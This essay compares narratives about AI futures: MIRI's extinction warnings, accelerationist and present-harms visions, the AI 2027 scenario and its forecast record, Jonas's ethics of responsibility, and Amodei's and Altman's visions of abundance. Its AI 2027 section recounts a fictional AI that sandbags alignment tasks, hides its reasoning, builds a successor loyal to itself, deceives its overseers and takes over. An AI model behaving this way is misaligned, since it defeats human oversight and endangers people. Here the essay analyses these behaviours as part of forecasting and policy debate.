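# Which Future to Aim At with AI: Dystopian, Utopian or Middle-Path Narratives, and Who Should Choose

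## What it means to aim at a future for AI

People who plan for advanced artificial intelligence (AI) work from some picture of the future, even if they never write it down. That picture shapes what they count as progress or danger, and what they will sacrifice to achieve one or avoid the other. Planners disagree about which picture to use and who has the right to choose it.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, aims to avoid human extinction from AI and has studied the technical side of that problem for two decades. In *The Problem*, MIRI says its research leadership would put the chance of extinction at "upward of 90%" if governments do not respond aggressively and soon, so it wants governments to halt the development of AI smarter than people. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen aims for abundance. In his October 2023 manifesto, which Fortune (2023) quoted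 at length, he looks forward to AI and energy "too cheap to meter" and a world where "all physical goods become as cheap as pencils", and he plans to get there by building faster. The philosopher William MacAskill aims for what he calls viatopia, a state of society that keeps many good futures within reach. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), he describes a choice between speeding AI up to cure disease and create wealth, and slowing it down to invest in wisdom, security and the ability to coordinate. MIRI and Andreessen have already chosen, but MacAskill thinks nobody can choose well without first knowing what state of the world they are trying to reach.

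### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. Definitions differ in the level of ability they require. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, requires human performance on all or almost all cognitive tasks, while *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult.

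Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. MIRI expects the step from AGI to superintelligence to be short, partly because computers already run much faster than brains and partly because a capable AI could help improve itself.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals, and respect the limits, that people intend for it. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists developers, users, specific communities and society as a whole as people whose intentions the system might follow, but does not specify which. A perfectly aligned system could therefore serve a good future or the future a dictator wants.

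Lock-in is a choice or arrangement that later generations cannot undo. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill considers "cannot" slightly too strict, because rulers who could change course but never want to would fix the future just as firmly.

### Warning, predicting and aiming

A story about the future can warn of an outcome to avoid, predict what will happen by default, or set a target. Each purpose has a different test for success. A prediction fails if the event does not happen. A warning succeeds if it prevents the event, so humanity's survival would not by itself show that MIRI was wrong to raise the alarm. A target can fail even if everyone reaches it, because they may dislike living in the future they aimed for.

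One text often has more than one purpose. MIRI's 90% prediction is conditional on governments failing to act, and MIRI published it to get them to act. Nobody in this debate proposes dystopia as a target. To "adopt the dark scenario" means to use it to plan how to prevent it. The best-known scenario for such planning is AI 2027, a detailed one from 2025 that includes an ending in which humanity dies out.

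Such stories deserve little trust as predictions. *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Avin, 2024) surveys the ways people explore the subject, from novels to expert surveys to role-playing exercises, and concludes that even well-researched forecasts by specialists tend to do badly. Specialists have only partial knowledge, trends change direction or jump, feedback loops go unnoticed, and forecasters get few chances to check their calibration. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, AI progress by 2030 could plausibly range from a plateau near current abilities to a dramatic acceleration.

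Avin would keep the stories anyway, because they widen the range of futures that people consider and give them a common language for arguing about which ones to "occupy or avoid". But he worries that the debate swings between utopia and dystopia and leaves the large space between them unexplored, a pattern he calls "the half pipe of doom", a phrase borrowed from the biologist Drew Endy.

A warning also doesn't specify which future to aim for. Even if a plan built on the dark scenario prevents extinction, humanity could still end up under a permanent dictatorship or in a merely mediocre future. MacAskill and Assadi (2026) make this case in *Beyond existential risk* against the philosopher Nick Bostrom's principle that anyone who cares about the long term should focus overwhelmingly on reducing existential risk (the risk of extinction or a comparably bad outcome). They say the principle makes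 sense only if nearly all possible futures are either close to worthless or close to the best possible. If many futures lie in between, it also matters which values, institutions and distribution of power get locked in. The obvious reply from MIRI's side is that survival has to come first, because the dead can't choose anything. That still leaves open what to do afterwards, and if the systems that end the emergency also fix who holds power, there may be no later chance to decide.

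Aiming at a future for AI makes sense only if people can influence which future they get. In *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) argues that they can, because the number of possible designs for advanced technologies grows exponentially and humanity will never build most of them. Which ones it does build depends on its ideas and institutions. Nielsen grants that simple technologies may develop along a roughly fixed path, as some people believe all technology does. He gave the talk at the Astera Institute, whose motto is "The future, faster", and addressed the title's question to his hosts.

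### Three camps and the stories they tell

*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) is the fullest comparison of these stories as political objects. It draws on the scholar Sheila Jasanoff's idea of a "sociotechnical imaginary", which is a vision of a desirable future that a group shares, that institutions support, and that people believe science and technology can deliver. The paper extends the idea to feared futures. It compares, on four dimensions, one manifesto-like text from each of three camps: MIRI's *The Problem* for those who fear extinction, Andreessen's manifesto for the accelerationists, and the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) for the critical scholars who start from present harms.

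| Dimension | Extinction camp | Accelerationists | Present-harms camp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision of the future | Superintelligence disempowers and kills humanity unless governments stop or strictly regulate it | Intelligence, energy and wealth feed one another until scarcity ends | Technology serves marginalised communities, who help to design it and may refuse it |
| Social order and values | Safety and survival; if AI is misaligned, everyone loses | Markets, ambition and achievement; "builders" lead and regulators obstruct | Mutual care, shared authorship, redistribution of resources |
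| Science and technology | Capable of great progress, but AI may take over the research and outrun human understanding | The only unlimited source of growth, and a cure for any material problem | Political through and through; community needs should steer it |
| Human agency | A narrow window for coordinated international action | Entrepreneurs and free markets, if governments stay out of the way | Organised communities, pushing against institutions that reproduce inequality |

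The third camp rejects the other two camps' debate. Its members say that surveillance, labour exploitation and racial bias are already happening, and that talk of extinction or limitless wealth draws attention away from these harms. DAIR describes its aim as creating "pathways to refuse, interrogate, and reshape AI systems together". It pays the community members who take part in its research, and it studies decision makers and technology elites, whom researchers have rarely studied. Its distinctive idea is that a community can be right to refuse a system even if it works exactly as designed. MIRI, by contrast, would forbid superintelligence because it believes the technology would kill people, and Andreessen would forbid almost nothing. DAIR also writes of daring to imagine better futures, "even those that today seem impossible", but it offers no finished picture and expects to work them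 out with the people concerned.

Oldenburg and Papyshev think the three texts share a fault, which they call determinism. Each text presents the future as fixed unless the world adopts its remedy: MIRI's global off-switch, Andreessen's unregulated innovation, or DAIR's grassroots mobilisation. Oldenburg and Papyshev think this crowds out other policies.

The charge seems only half right. "This will happen unless you act" is a conditional prediction, and people who believed the future was settled would have no reason to write to governments about it. The charge fits DAIR worst, since the institute's stated purpose is to reshape AI. But the comparison does show that each of the three texts recognises roughly one kind of human action as adequate. The sample is also small, with one text for each camp and a single investor representing all accelerationists, and Oldenburg and Papyshev themselves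 call their results a snapshot.

Oldenburg and Papyshev find the same way of thinking in law. The European Union's AI Act sorts systems into risk classes in advance, as if a system's danger stayed the same wherever people used it. The 2023 US executive order set a regulatory trigger at 10²⁶ computing operations, as if more computation simply meant more danger. The next administration's order described AI as a race for national leadership, which is much closer to Andreessen's story. Oldenburg and Papyshev do not claim to know how the stories got into these documents, whether through lobbying, the press or some other channel. These parallels are weak evidence that narratives cause policy, because a law can resemble a story without being influenced by it.

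They propose governing by evidence. Governments would record the harm and good that AI systems actually do, test rules in pilots, revise them, and give people who are harmed a way to complain and get redress. The public would help decide what counts as a good result. They cite South Korea's response to COVID-19, which was fast and changed as the data came in, to answer critics who expect endless pilots and no decisions.

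The hardest objection, from people who worry about human extinction, is that nobody can learn from a catastrophe that leaves no survivors. Oldenburg and Papyshev answer with the example of nuclear power, where American regulators tightened the rules after accidents such as Three Mile Island and Fukushima. They concede that the comparison has a weakness, because people survived those accidents and could tighten the rules, and they leave the question unresolved.

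MIRI holds that many of the problems of aligning a superintelligence do not appear in weaker systems, so developers will have to solve them on the first critical try. If that is correct, learning from incidents will stop working when it matters most, and planning around sudden extinction is prudent. If dangerous failures instead appear first in small, survivable forms, the pragmatic approach can catch them, and planning around sudden extinction would misdirect effort. The pragmatic approach suits harms that recur and can be repaired, but it has no good answer yet to a harm that happens only once.

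### Who gets to choose

The three camps also disagree about who should decide. MIRI's remedy needs central coordination between governments, Andreessen trusts entrepreneurs and markets, and DAIR wants a say for the people AI development usually leaves out. In an essay on AI law, Claire Boine argues that the stories policymakers tell themselves determine what regulation covers, and concludes that "narrative choice is in itself a form of governance". If so, it is fair to ask what gives anyone the right to choose the narrative.

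Who should choose the future is a separate question from which future is best. A company's board and an elected parliament might choose the same future, but citizens would still be in a different position under each, because they can vote out only the parliament. The difference grows with lock-in, since whoever makes the first choice may also decide whether anyone can revise it.

By default, AI companies choose which future to aim at. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* explains that, assuming alignment is possible, the first project to build AGI has to decide what constitution or specification to align it to. The obvious arrangement is to give the project's governing board the last word wherever that document is unclear or needs changing. If AGI then leads quickly to superintelligence, the board's authority extends to whatever the superintelligence can do. *Persistent Path-Dependence*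 describes how a dominant power could make such an arrangement last. It could give an AGI the goal of enforcing a constitution, store copies of the AGI in several places, and periodically reload the original to check that its successors have not drifted. Some critics think the transfer of power to AI companies has already begun. *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us* (2026), an essay in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, compares these companies to the East India Company, a private firm that collected taxes and raised armies before the British Crown stepped in.

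Governments are the usual alternative, and the companies sometimes suggest them too. In 2023 OpenAI suggested that major governments might set up a joint project, or that developers might agree to a yearly limit on growth in AI capability, backed by a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency. More recently its chief executive, Sam Altman, called for a debate on whether elected governments or "unelected private companies" should have more power over advanced AI. Open Forum's *Gods and demons*, which reports his call for a debate, notes that OpenAI had just signed a US defence contract.

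Experts and the public are also candidates to make this choice. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large technological risks, drafted a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is both "broad scientific consensus" on its safety and "strong public buy-in" (reprinted in DebateUS's *Debating Superintelligence*). Under that wording, lifting the ban would require the agreement of both groups. The statement gives no method for measuring public buy-in.

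Correa da Silva (2025) argues in *Ethics through the Facets of Artificial Intelligence* that coordinated action works only if a population openly accepts the goal, which is a practical reason to involve the public. He also thinks interested groups already use scenarios about AI to steer decisions in their favor. Public acceptance of a goal counts for less if the people who profit from it also wrote the scenario that made it attractive.

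The last candidate is AI itself, acting on human wishes. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, once proposed that an AI act on what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought longer, which he called coherent extrapolated volition. The choice would still come from people, but the AI would work out what they would choose.

The same four questions apply to scenarios, manifestos, training experiments and ballots. What future does the narrative describe? Is it meant to warn, to predict or to set a target? Who chose it, and with what authority? What did it change in people's beliefs, in policy or in the behaviour of AI systems? The last question is usually the hardest to answer, because a narrative can spread widely without anyone checking whether it affected any decisions.

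## AI 2027: planning to avoid a catastrophe

Five writers published AI 2027 on April 3, 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, was the lead author, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it engaging. Another of the five, the forecaster Eli Lifland, said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that plenty of people said AI might take over but weren't "gaming out what that would actually look like". So the five wanted to write a plausible story that ran from the present to the end. According to Rodriguez and Cox, millions of people have read AI 2027, including US Vice President Vance.

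### From coding agents to a vote

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which is three to nine months ahead of its competitors. OpenBrain focuses on building AI that can do AI research, because a company that automates its own research can advance faster than the others. *AI 2027* measures this speedup with a progress multiplier. A multiplier of 1.5 means that the company's algorithms improve as much in one week as they would in a week and a half without AI.

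In the story, the multiplier reaches 1.5 in early 2026 and 3 in January 2027. In March 2027, a model called Agent-3 overtakes the best human programmers. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of it, which do the work of 50,000 top programmers working at thirty times human speed. The multiplier rises only to 4, because extra programming labour brings diminishing returns and other parts of research become the bottleneck.

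China starts with about 12% of the world's AI computing power. In mid-2026 its government begins to merge the country's AI research into one project, and in February 2027 its spies steal the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of Agent-2. By late summer China is two months behind OpenBrain, and officials in both countries think that a small lead in AI could decide a war.

In September OpenBrain has Agent-4, which does a year's worth of algorithmic research every week. It is misaligned, although nobody intended that. "AI 2027" attributes this to training that mostly rewards success at hard tasks. Outside a narrow range of checkable questions, the trainers can't tell an honest answer from one that only looks honest. The model therefore ends up with a drive to succeed at tasks and push AI research forward, and it treats the company's written rules as an annoyance. OpenBrain has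 also let its models reason in a dense internal code that people can't read. Agent-4's next job is to design its successor, which it plans to make loyal to itself.

The company finds worrying but inconclusive evidence against Agent-4. The model does better at some alignment tasks when the monitors add random noise to it, which suggests that it had been doing them badly on purpose. Other probes suggest that it thinks about deception and takeover more than its work requires. A whistleblower leaks the safety team's memo to the *New York Times*, and the government sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders. The committee must decide on this evidence whether to stop using Agent-4, and the story splits at its vote. AI 2027's *Summary* points out that the people deciding would lose a lot of power if they slowed down.

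### The race ending and the slowdown ending

In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to carry on. OpenBrain applies quick fixes that make the warning signs go away, and Agent-4 builds Agent-5 to make the world safe for Agent-4. Agent-5 wins people over because it is extremely good at ordinary lobbying and office politics. By the end of 2028, AI-run factories are producing a million robots a month. In 2029, America and China sign a peace treaty and replace their AIs with a jointly designed one, but it serves the two misaligned AIs it replaced. By then most diseases have cures, poverty has ended, and most people think alignment worked. In mid-2030, the AI releases biological weapons in major cities to clear the land people live on, killing nearly everyone. For about two years before that, the darkest version of the story looks much like the abundance Andreessen promises.

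In the slowdown ending, the same committee votes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain cuts the shared memory that lets copies of Agent-4 coordinate, brings in several dozen outside researchers and questions isolated copies until their lies contradict one another. It then shuts Agent-4 down and builds Safer-1, which reasons in plain English. This slows progress, because Safer-1 multiplies the pace of AI research by 20, compared with 70 for Agent-4. To stay ahead of China, the President merges the other leading American AI projects into OpenBrain, which then holds half of the world's AI computing power. Later models are aligned and more capable, and superintelligence arrives in April 2028. The American superintelligence makes a secret bargain with China's AI, which is misaligned and betrays its government in return for resources in space. By the early 2030s, the Chinese Communist Party has fallen in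 a bloodless coup and countries are joining a world government that the United States controls.

People survive in this ending, but ten to twenty executives and officials have held power over everyone else, and things go well because those few mostly behave decently. AI 2027 acknowledges this risk in its summary, which includes the lesson that whoever fully controls a superintelligence could seize power and keep it. So the more hopeful ending still contains the lock-in that worries MacAskill and Assadi.

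### What the authors claimed for it

*AI 2027* describes its goal as "predictive accuracy" and says that it is "not a recommendation or exhortation". Its authors wrote one period at a time, asking what would happen next, until they reached an ending. They then discarded the draft and started again, many times. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They wrote the race ending first, as the outcome they found most plausible, and added the slowdown ending to show a more hopeful one. AI 2027's *Footnotes* describes the slowdown ending as harder to write, because the authors had to reach a good outcome from a bad starting position. In MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, MIRI researcher Max Harms praises the scenario but calls the race ending the only realistic path and says that the slowdown ending relies on "wildly optimistic miracles".

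Any forecast of this kind attracts the suspicion that its authors are mixing prediction with recommendation, as some people do, in the hope that the prediction will fulfil itself. In its footnotes, AI 2027 says that its authors are "emphatically" not doing this and hope the story does not come true.

The disclaimer in AI 2027 is narrower than it first sounds. In an appendix, AI 2027 rejects many of the choices people make in both endings, but it does say that slowing down is better than racing. Readers are unlikely to miss that preference when one vote leads to extinction and the other to a "new age". AI 2027 is both a forecast and a warning. The forecasters had no mandate to choose a future for everyone, and they didn't need one to make a forecast, but a forecast that reaches the Vice President can still influence the choice.

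### How the forecasts have held up

The title of AI 2027 misled many readers. In April 2025 its authors thought 2027 was the most likely single year for AGI to arrive, but their medians (the dates by which each gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving) ranged from 2028 to 2035. These views are consistent because a forecaster can think one year more likely than any other and still put most of the probability on later years.

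In early 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its predictions for 2025 (*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, 2026). It estimated that progress on the measurable predictions was at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and judged most of the qualitative ones to be on track.

| Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|
| 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of coding ability, by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company earns $18 billion a year | About $20 billion (OpenAI) |
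| Leading company worth $500 billion in June 2025 | Reached by October 2025 (OpenAI) |
| Leading US company 3–9 months ahead of the others | About 0–2 months |
| Speed-up of AI research from AI tools | Behind the forecast |

The team averaged its results by category to get 65%, because nearly half of the individual predictions concern computing power. A plain average of all the predictions gives 75%. The team also graded its own predictions, so an outside view is useful. FutureSearch, a forecasting group, had studied the team's models in 2025 and expected slower progress. One of its forecasters recalls that the scenario seemed far-fetched at the time, but writes that a year later many of its specific predictions look "scarily close" to reality.

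During 2025 the AI 2027 team pushed back its forecasts for the later stages. Newspapers reported that the team had "delayed" the end of humanity, which it disputed in AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for full coding automation forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. Full coding automation here means the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Part of the reason for the change was data from METR, an independent evaluator, on the length of coding tasks that AI can complete. Kokotajlo now thought this length was doubling every 4 months, rather than every 5.5 as the team had estimated earlier. He also lowered the task length he thought full automation required,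 from tasks that take a person three years to tasks that take one year, because a new model had impressed him.

That second change was a judgement call, and the team later conceded how much its forecasts depend on such calls. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledge that nobody knows what task length corresponds to full automation, or whether any finite length does. They added two other methods, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and one based on revenue, and their forecast timelines became slightly shorter.

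The largest revision came on November 10, 2026. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI now speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7, which puts reality five months ahead of the scenario on that measure. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their model had given this less than a 4% chance. All of them now expect that in 2027 a company will probably have AI researchers good enough to replace its entire human research staff, unless developers deliberately slow down. They call for the whole industry to pause, or at least slow substantially, and then for an international agreement.

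Much of this rests on one estimate, which METR says could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. Still, 2027 is now the team's central forecast for the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher, whereas before it was only the most likely of many possible years.

The record so far concerns the speed of AI progress. It provides much less evidence about whether an AI would deceive its makers and take over, as happens in the story from late 2027 onward, so a reader could accept every number above and still doubt that part.

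### The case for starting from the worst

The philosopher Hans Jonas gave a reason to plan around a catastrophe even when it is uncertain. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), he argued that where everything is at stake, a prophecy of doom deserves more weight than a prophecy of bliss.

Jonas starts by observing that technology has given people the power to end or deform human life, while their ability to foresee the consequences of their actions lags behind. Evolution works in small steps that leave room for mistakes, whereas technology takes large steps, which have many more ways to go wrong than right. Technological developments also gather momentum, so people are freer to steer them at the beginning than later.

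Jonas accepts that everyone who acts takes some risk with other people's interests, since life would be impossible otherwise. But he thinks nobody may stake the existence of humanity, or what makes a life genuinely human. In his view, humanity has an unconditional duty to go on existing, even though an individual may choose to die. His one exception is that a leader may risk everything to prevent a supreme evil, but never to gain a supreme good, which people can live without. For decisions of this kind, Jonas would treat a possible catastrophe as if it were certain, reversing Descartes, who treated anything doubtful as if it were false.

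In the race ending, the majority voting on Agent-4 wants proof of misalignment before it will stop. Jonas's rule would put the burden of proof on the people who want to continue.

He also thought that people have a duty to imagine distant harms and to let themselves feel the fear that fits them. This is hard to do. In *The sirens of the AI apocalypse*, Mudd cites the philosopher Günther Anders, who argued after Hiroshima that people can produce far more than they can imagine. Anders called this disparity the "Promethean gap". Mudd writes that nuclear war has the image of the mushroom cloud, while losing control of a superintelligence is described in terms of probabilities and alignment failures. AI 2027 is one attempt to fill the gap, with a story that includes specific months, votes and named models.

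The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy, who drew on both Jonas and Anders, argues in *Pour un catastrophisme éclairé* (2002, title usually translated as "enlightened doomsaying") that people often know a catastrophe is coming and still don't believe it. More information won't help them. He attributes this partly to the ordinary picture of time, in which the future branches and people choose among the branches. On that picture, a preventable catastrophe is only one possibility among others, and it doesn't feel real until it happens.

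Dupuy proposes a different picture, which he calls projected time, in which people treat the future as fixed and let their image of it guide what they do now. He took the model from French economic planning, whose planners looked for an image of the future attractive and believable enough that people would act to bring it about. Dupuy instead wants an image of the future repellent and believable enough that people will act to prevent it.

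If people succeed in avoiding the catastrophe, though, it was never the fixed future, and they had nothing to react to. Dupuy answers with the example of nuclear deterrence, which he thinks has kept the peace because everyone knows that a war could still start by accident. People must keep seeing the catastrophe as something that will happen "barring" luck and constant vigilance, and never declare the danger over. It is debatable whether this resolves the paradox or only renames it, but it makes more sense as practical advice, because people who have escaped a danger should not conclude that it was imaginary.

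AI 2027 only partly follows Dupuy. Its race ending is concrete and reads like history, but readers can take comfort in the alternative ending. Including a second ending may be wise, since people who think doom is certain may give up. How frightening messages affect people is an empirical question, as is whether AI models learn bad behaviour by reading about it.

### Scoring a warning that works

When a warning leads people to prevent a disaster, it is hard to show afterwards that the warning was right. Suppose governments slow AI down in 2027 and no takeover follows. Kokotajlo will say the slowdown prevented it, a sceptic will say there was nothing to prevent, and the outcome will be consistent with both claims. Jonas anticipated this problem and thought it unjust to mock alarmists afterwards, since their warnings may be the reason the predicted event didn't happen. That is fair to alarmists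 who were right about the danger, but anyone who raises a false alarm can use the same defence.

Scoring the predicted steps toward a catastrophe helps people judge a warning even if they act on it and the catastrophe never happens. AI 2027 made dated predictions partly so that people could "evaluate years later who was right", and its predictions for 2025 came due before anyone had acted on the warning. Stating a forecast's conditions also helps. The November forecast assumes no deliberate slowdown, so if one happens, the forecast shouldn't count as either right or wrong. Researchers can also test for the mechanism directly, as chemists did when they measured damage to the ozone layer while it was still small. For AI, they could check whether current models deceive the people who train them, and whether they do it more as they become more capable. A warning that offers no such checks deserves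 less trust, even when the stakes are high.

### Dark scenarios on the other side

The more serious problem with Jonas's rule is that both sides can use it. Mudd describes how Andreessen's manifesto presents hesitation as a cause of preventable suffering and death, because AI might have cured the diseases people die of in the meantime. In AI 2027, the faction that wants to continue also has a dark scenario, since a pause could hand China the lead and with it "control over the future".

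If racing and slowing down both carry some probability of total catastrophe, a rule that compares only their worst outcomes gives no reason to prefer either. Choosing between them requires judging which probability is larger, and that depends on the uncertain forecasts the rule was supposed to make unnecessary.

Jonas has a good reply to the objection that slowing AI down would delay cures for disease. People would die waiting, and anyone who wants to slow AI down should count those deaths. But humanity survives a delay and can find the cures later, while it can't recover from extinction. An accelerationist may answer that the loss is total for each person who dies waiting. The disagreement is then about whether humanity's survival matters over and above the lives of the people now alive. Jonas thought it did, and anyone who disagrees won't accept his rule.

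The danger of a rival's victory is harder to dismiss, because a permanent dictatorship might destroy the genuinely human life that Jonas also wanted to protect. One reply is that if nobody can align a superintelligence, the country that builds it first will not control it and so will not have won. Another is that an agreement between the rivals would remove the dilemma, provided each side could check on the other. Kokotajlo's team seeks such an agreement in its later plan, asking the United States and China for a "verified slowdown", according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In the team's own slowdown ending, however, diplomats discuss an agreement in December 2027 and achieve nothing, because neither government wants to seem to give in and neither trusts the verification.

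### "If anyone builds it"

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI give the starkest version of the dark narrative in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025). They argue that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods, everyone will die.

Yudkowsky and Soares begin with how developers make AI. Developers grow a model by adjusting billions of numbers until it performs well, and nobody understands what those numbers mean. Training for good performance doesn't determine what the system will want. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, yet humans invented contraception and artificial sweeteners. They argue that a superintelligence would likewise end up with strange preferences, that keeping people alive would be the best way to satisfy few of them, and that it would be able to get its way. They tell a story of how this might happen but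 put little weight on the details. They compare their position to playing chess against a far stronger program, where a person can predict the result without predicting the moves.

AI 2027 leaves room for a good outcome if developers slow down and read their models' reasoning. Yudkowsky and Soares leave almost none, so they want an international treaty that bans the development of superintelligence everywhere. They want governments to gather the most powerful chips in monitored data centres, and they suggest making it illegal to keep more than about eight of the best 2024 chips outside them. They would also ban research into more efficient AI methods. If a country built an unmonitored data centre and diplomacy failed, they think other countries should be prepared to destroy it by force.

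Clara Collier, the editor of *Asterisk*, disputes MIRI's claim that humanity gets only one try in *More Was Possible* (2025), her review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. She argues that the claim would follow if AI jumped suddenly from harmless to overwhelming, but that the book gives little argument for such a jump. Gradual progress, she says, would let researchers learn from weaker systems first.

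Harms replied for MIRI's side in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025) that the argument doesn't depend on a sudden jump. However slowly AI improves, there will be a first system that could take over if it tried, and methods tested only on systems too weak to take over will have to work on it.

He is right that there must be a first such system, but his reply doesn't establish how much it will differ from the one before it, and Collier's hope depends on the difference being small. AI 2027 suggests a further reason for worry even if she is right. The researchers in the scenario get their warning from a system that could not yet take over, and they understand it well enough to write the memo, but in the race ending the committee reads their case and votes to continue.

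## Visions of abundance and the case for utopian thinking

The leaders of the largest AI companies mostly describe the future they want as one of abundance. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has done so in the most detail, in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He was better known at the time for his warnings, and he explained that he had kept quiet about the benefits partly because a company chief who talks about them sounds like a propagandist. He wrote the essay because he thought people needed something to fight for, and not only fear, to get through a dangerous transition.

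### What Amodei and Altman promise

Amodei writes about "powerful AI", meaning a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can work alone on a task for days or weeks. He imagines millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times faster than a person, and calls them "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He thought such AI could arrive as early as 2026 or take much longer.

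Amodei's forecasts depend on how much the extra intelligence would help. Experiments take time, data may be missing, some systems are too chaotic to predict, laws and habits get in the way, and physics sets limits. So he doesn't expect scientists who work a hundred times faster to make science advance a hundred times faster. For biology he expects roughly a tenfold speed-up, which would fit 50 to 100 years of progress into five to ten, because a few broad discoveries, such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR, drive much of the progress in the field, and he thinks more talented researchers would make many more of them.

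| Area | What Amodei thinks possible within 5–10 years of powerful AI |
|---|---|
| Infectious disease | Prevention or treatment of nearly all natural infections |
| Cancer | Deaths and new cases down by 95% or more |
| Mental illness | Cures for most conditions |
| Lifespan | Doubled, to about 150 years |
| Poor countries | In a "dream scenario", growth of 20% a year, which would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's 2024 income per person |

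Some of these forecasts are better argued than others. Amodei supports the one about lifespan by noting that life expectancy almost doubled in the twentieth century, so a compressed twenty-first century might double it again. But much of the earlier gain came from saving infants and children, a gain rich countries can't repeat. A lifespan of 150 would require medicine to slow ageing itself.

Amodei is less confident about economics, and least confident about politics. He sees no built-in reason for AI to favour democracy, so he proposes that a coalition of democracies gain a lead in AI, keep advanced chips from its rivals, and offer other countries a share of the benefits in return for their support. His vision of abundance includes a plan for who should hold power during the transition.

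Abundance also depends on who gets the money. Lee (2026), in *AGI 시대는 유토피아인가 디스토피아인가* (roughly, "Is the age of AGI a utopia or a dystopia?"), compares Amodei's forecasts with three other scenarios and concludes that institutions for sharing wealth matter more than the speed of the technology. Lee argues that AGI would bring abundance if there were something like Norway's oil fund, but would otherwise act like the "resource curse", in which a country's mineral wealth leaves most of its people no better off.

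Sam Altman of OpenAI published a shorter essay, *The Gentle Singularity*, in June 2025. It describes progress that speeds itself up. AI helps researchers build better AI, and once people have made the first million or so humanoid robots in the ordinary way, the robots could run the supply chains that produce more robots, chip factories and data centres. The cost of intelligence would then fall towards the cost of electricity. Altman expected systems that could produce novel insights in 2026, robots doing real-world tasks in 2027, and abundant intelligence and energy in the 2030s. He calls this singularity gentle because people get used to each step. In his account, whole classes of jobs disappear, but the world gets rich fast enough to afford new policies, and people still love their families and swim in lakes.

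Altman proposes solving alignment first, then making superintelligence cheap and widely available so that no person, company or country controls too much of it. He wants society to agree on broad limits for its use and says this conversation should start soon. In the same essay he says the takeoff has already started, so by his account the discussion of limits would begin after the development it is meant to govern.

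Other company visions go further. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has said that AGI will let people colonise the galaxy "beginning in 2030" (Wilkins, 2025, *Google DeepMind CEO Says AI Will Let Us "Colonize the Galaxy"*). According to Truthdig's *The Endgame of Edgelord Eschatology*, Google's co-founder Larry Page considers digital life the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution, and expects a good outcome if people let digital minds go free. Many people would call that a dystopia. In his book *More Everything Forever*, the writer Adam Becker argues that such visions are implausible and morally fraught, according to Science News' *Tech billionaires' vision of an AI-dominated future is flawed — and dangerous*.

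### How Amodei came to ask for a slowdown

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei returned to the dangers of AI. He worried about AI systems that pursue their own goals, terrorists who use AI to make biological weapons, rulers or companies that use it to seize power, mass unemployment with extreme concentrations of wealth, and the side effects of very fast change. He thought powerful AI might be only one or two years away. He still expected the good future to come after these dangers, so he compared the present to adolescence.

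In that essay he rejected stopping AI development, or even slowing it substantially. He argued that the recipe for powerful AI was so simple that if one company held back, others would soon catch up. If all the democracies held back, the dictatorships would carry on. He did allow for a slight slowdown, since the democracies could gain a lead of a few years by denying China advanced chips and use some of that time to build more carefully.

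By September 2026 he had gone further, calling on the leading companies in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to improve their models more slowly. Goertzel (2026), in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"*, recounts that Altman and Elon Musk quickly signed on, Hassabis did so more cautiously, and the Trump White House pushed back. Shortly before the call, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic left the industry, saying that the people building AI privately believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

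On November 30, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced that his company, Anthropic, had put off pretraining its next model until January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. He said that no incident had prompted the delay, and Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would likely postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days.

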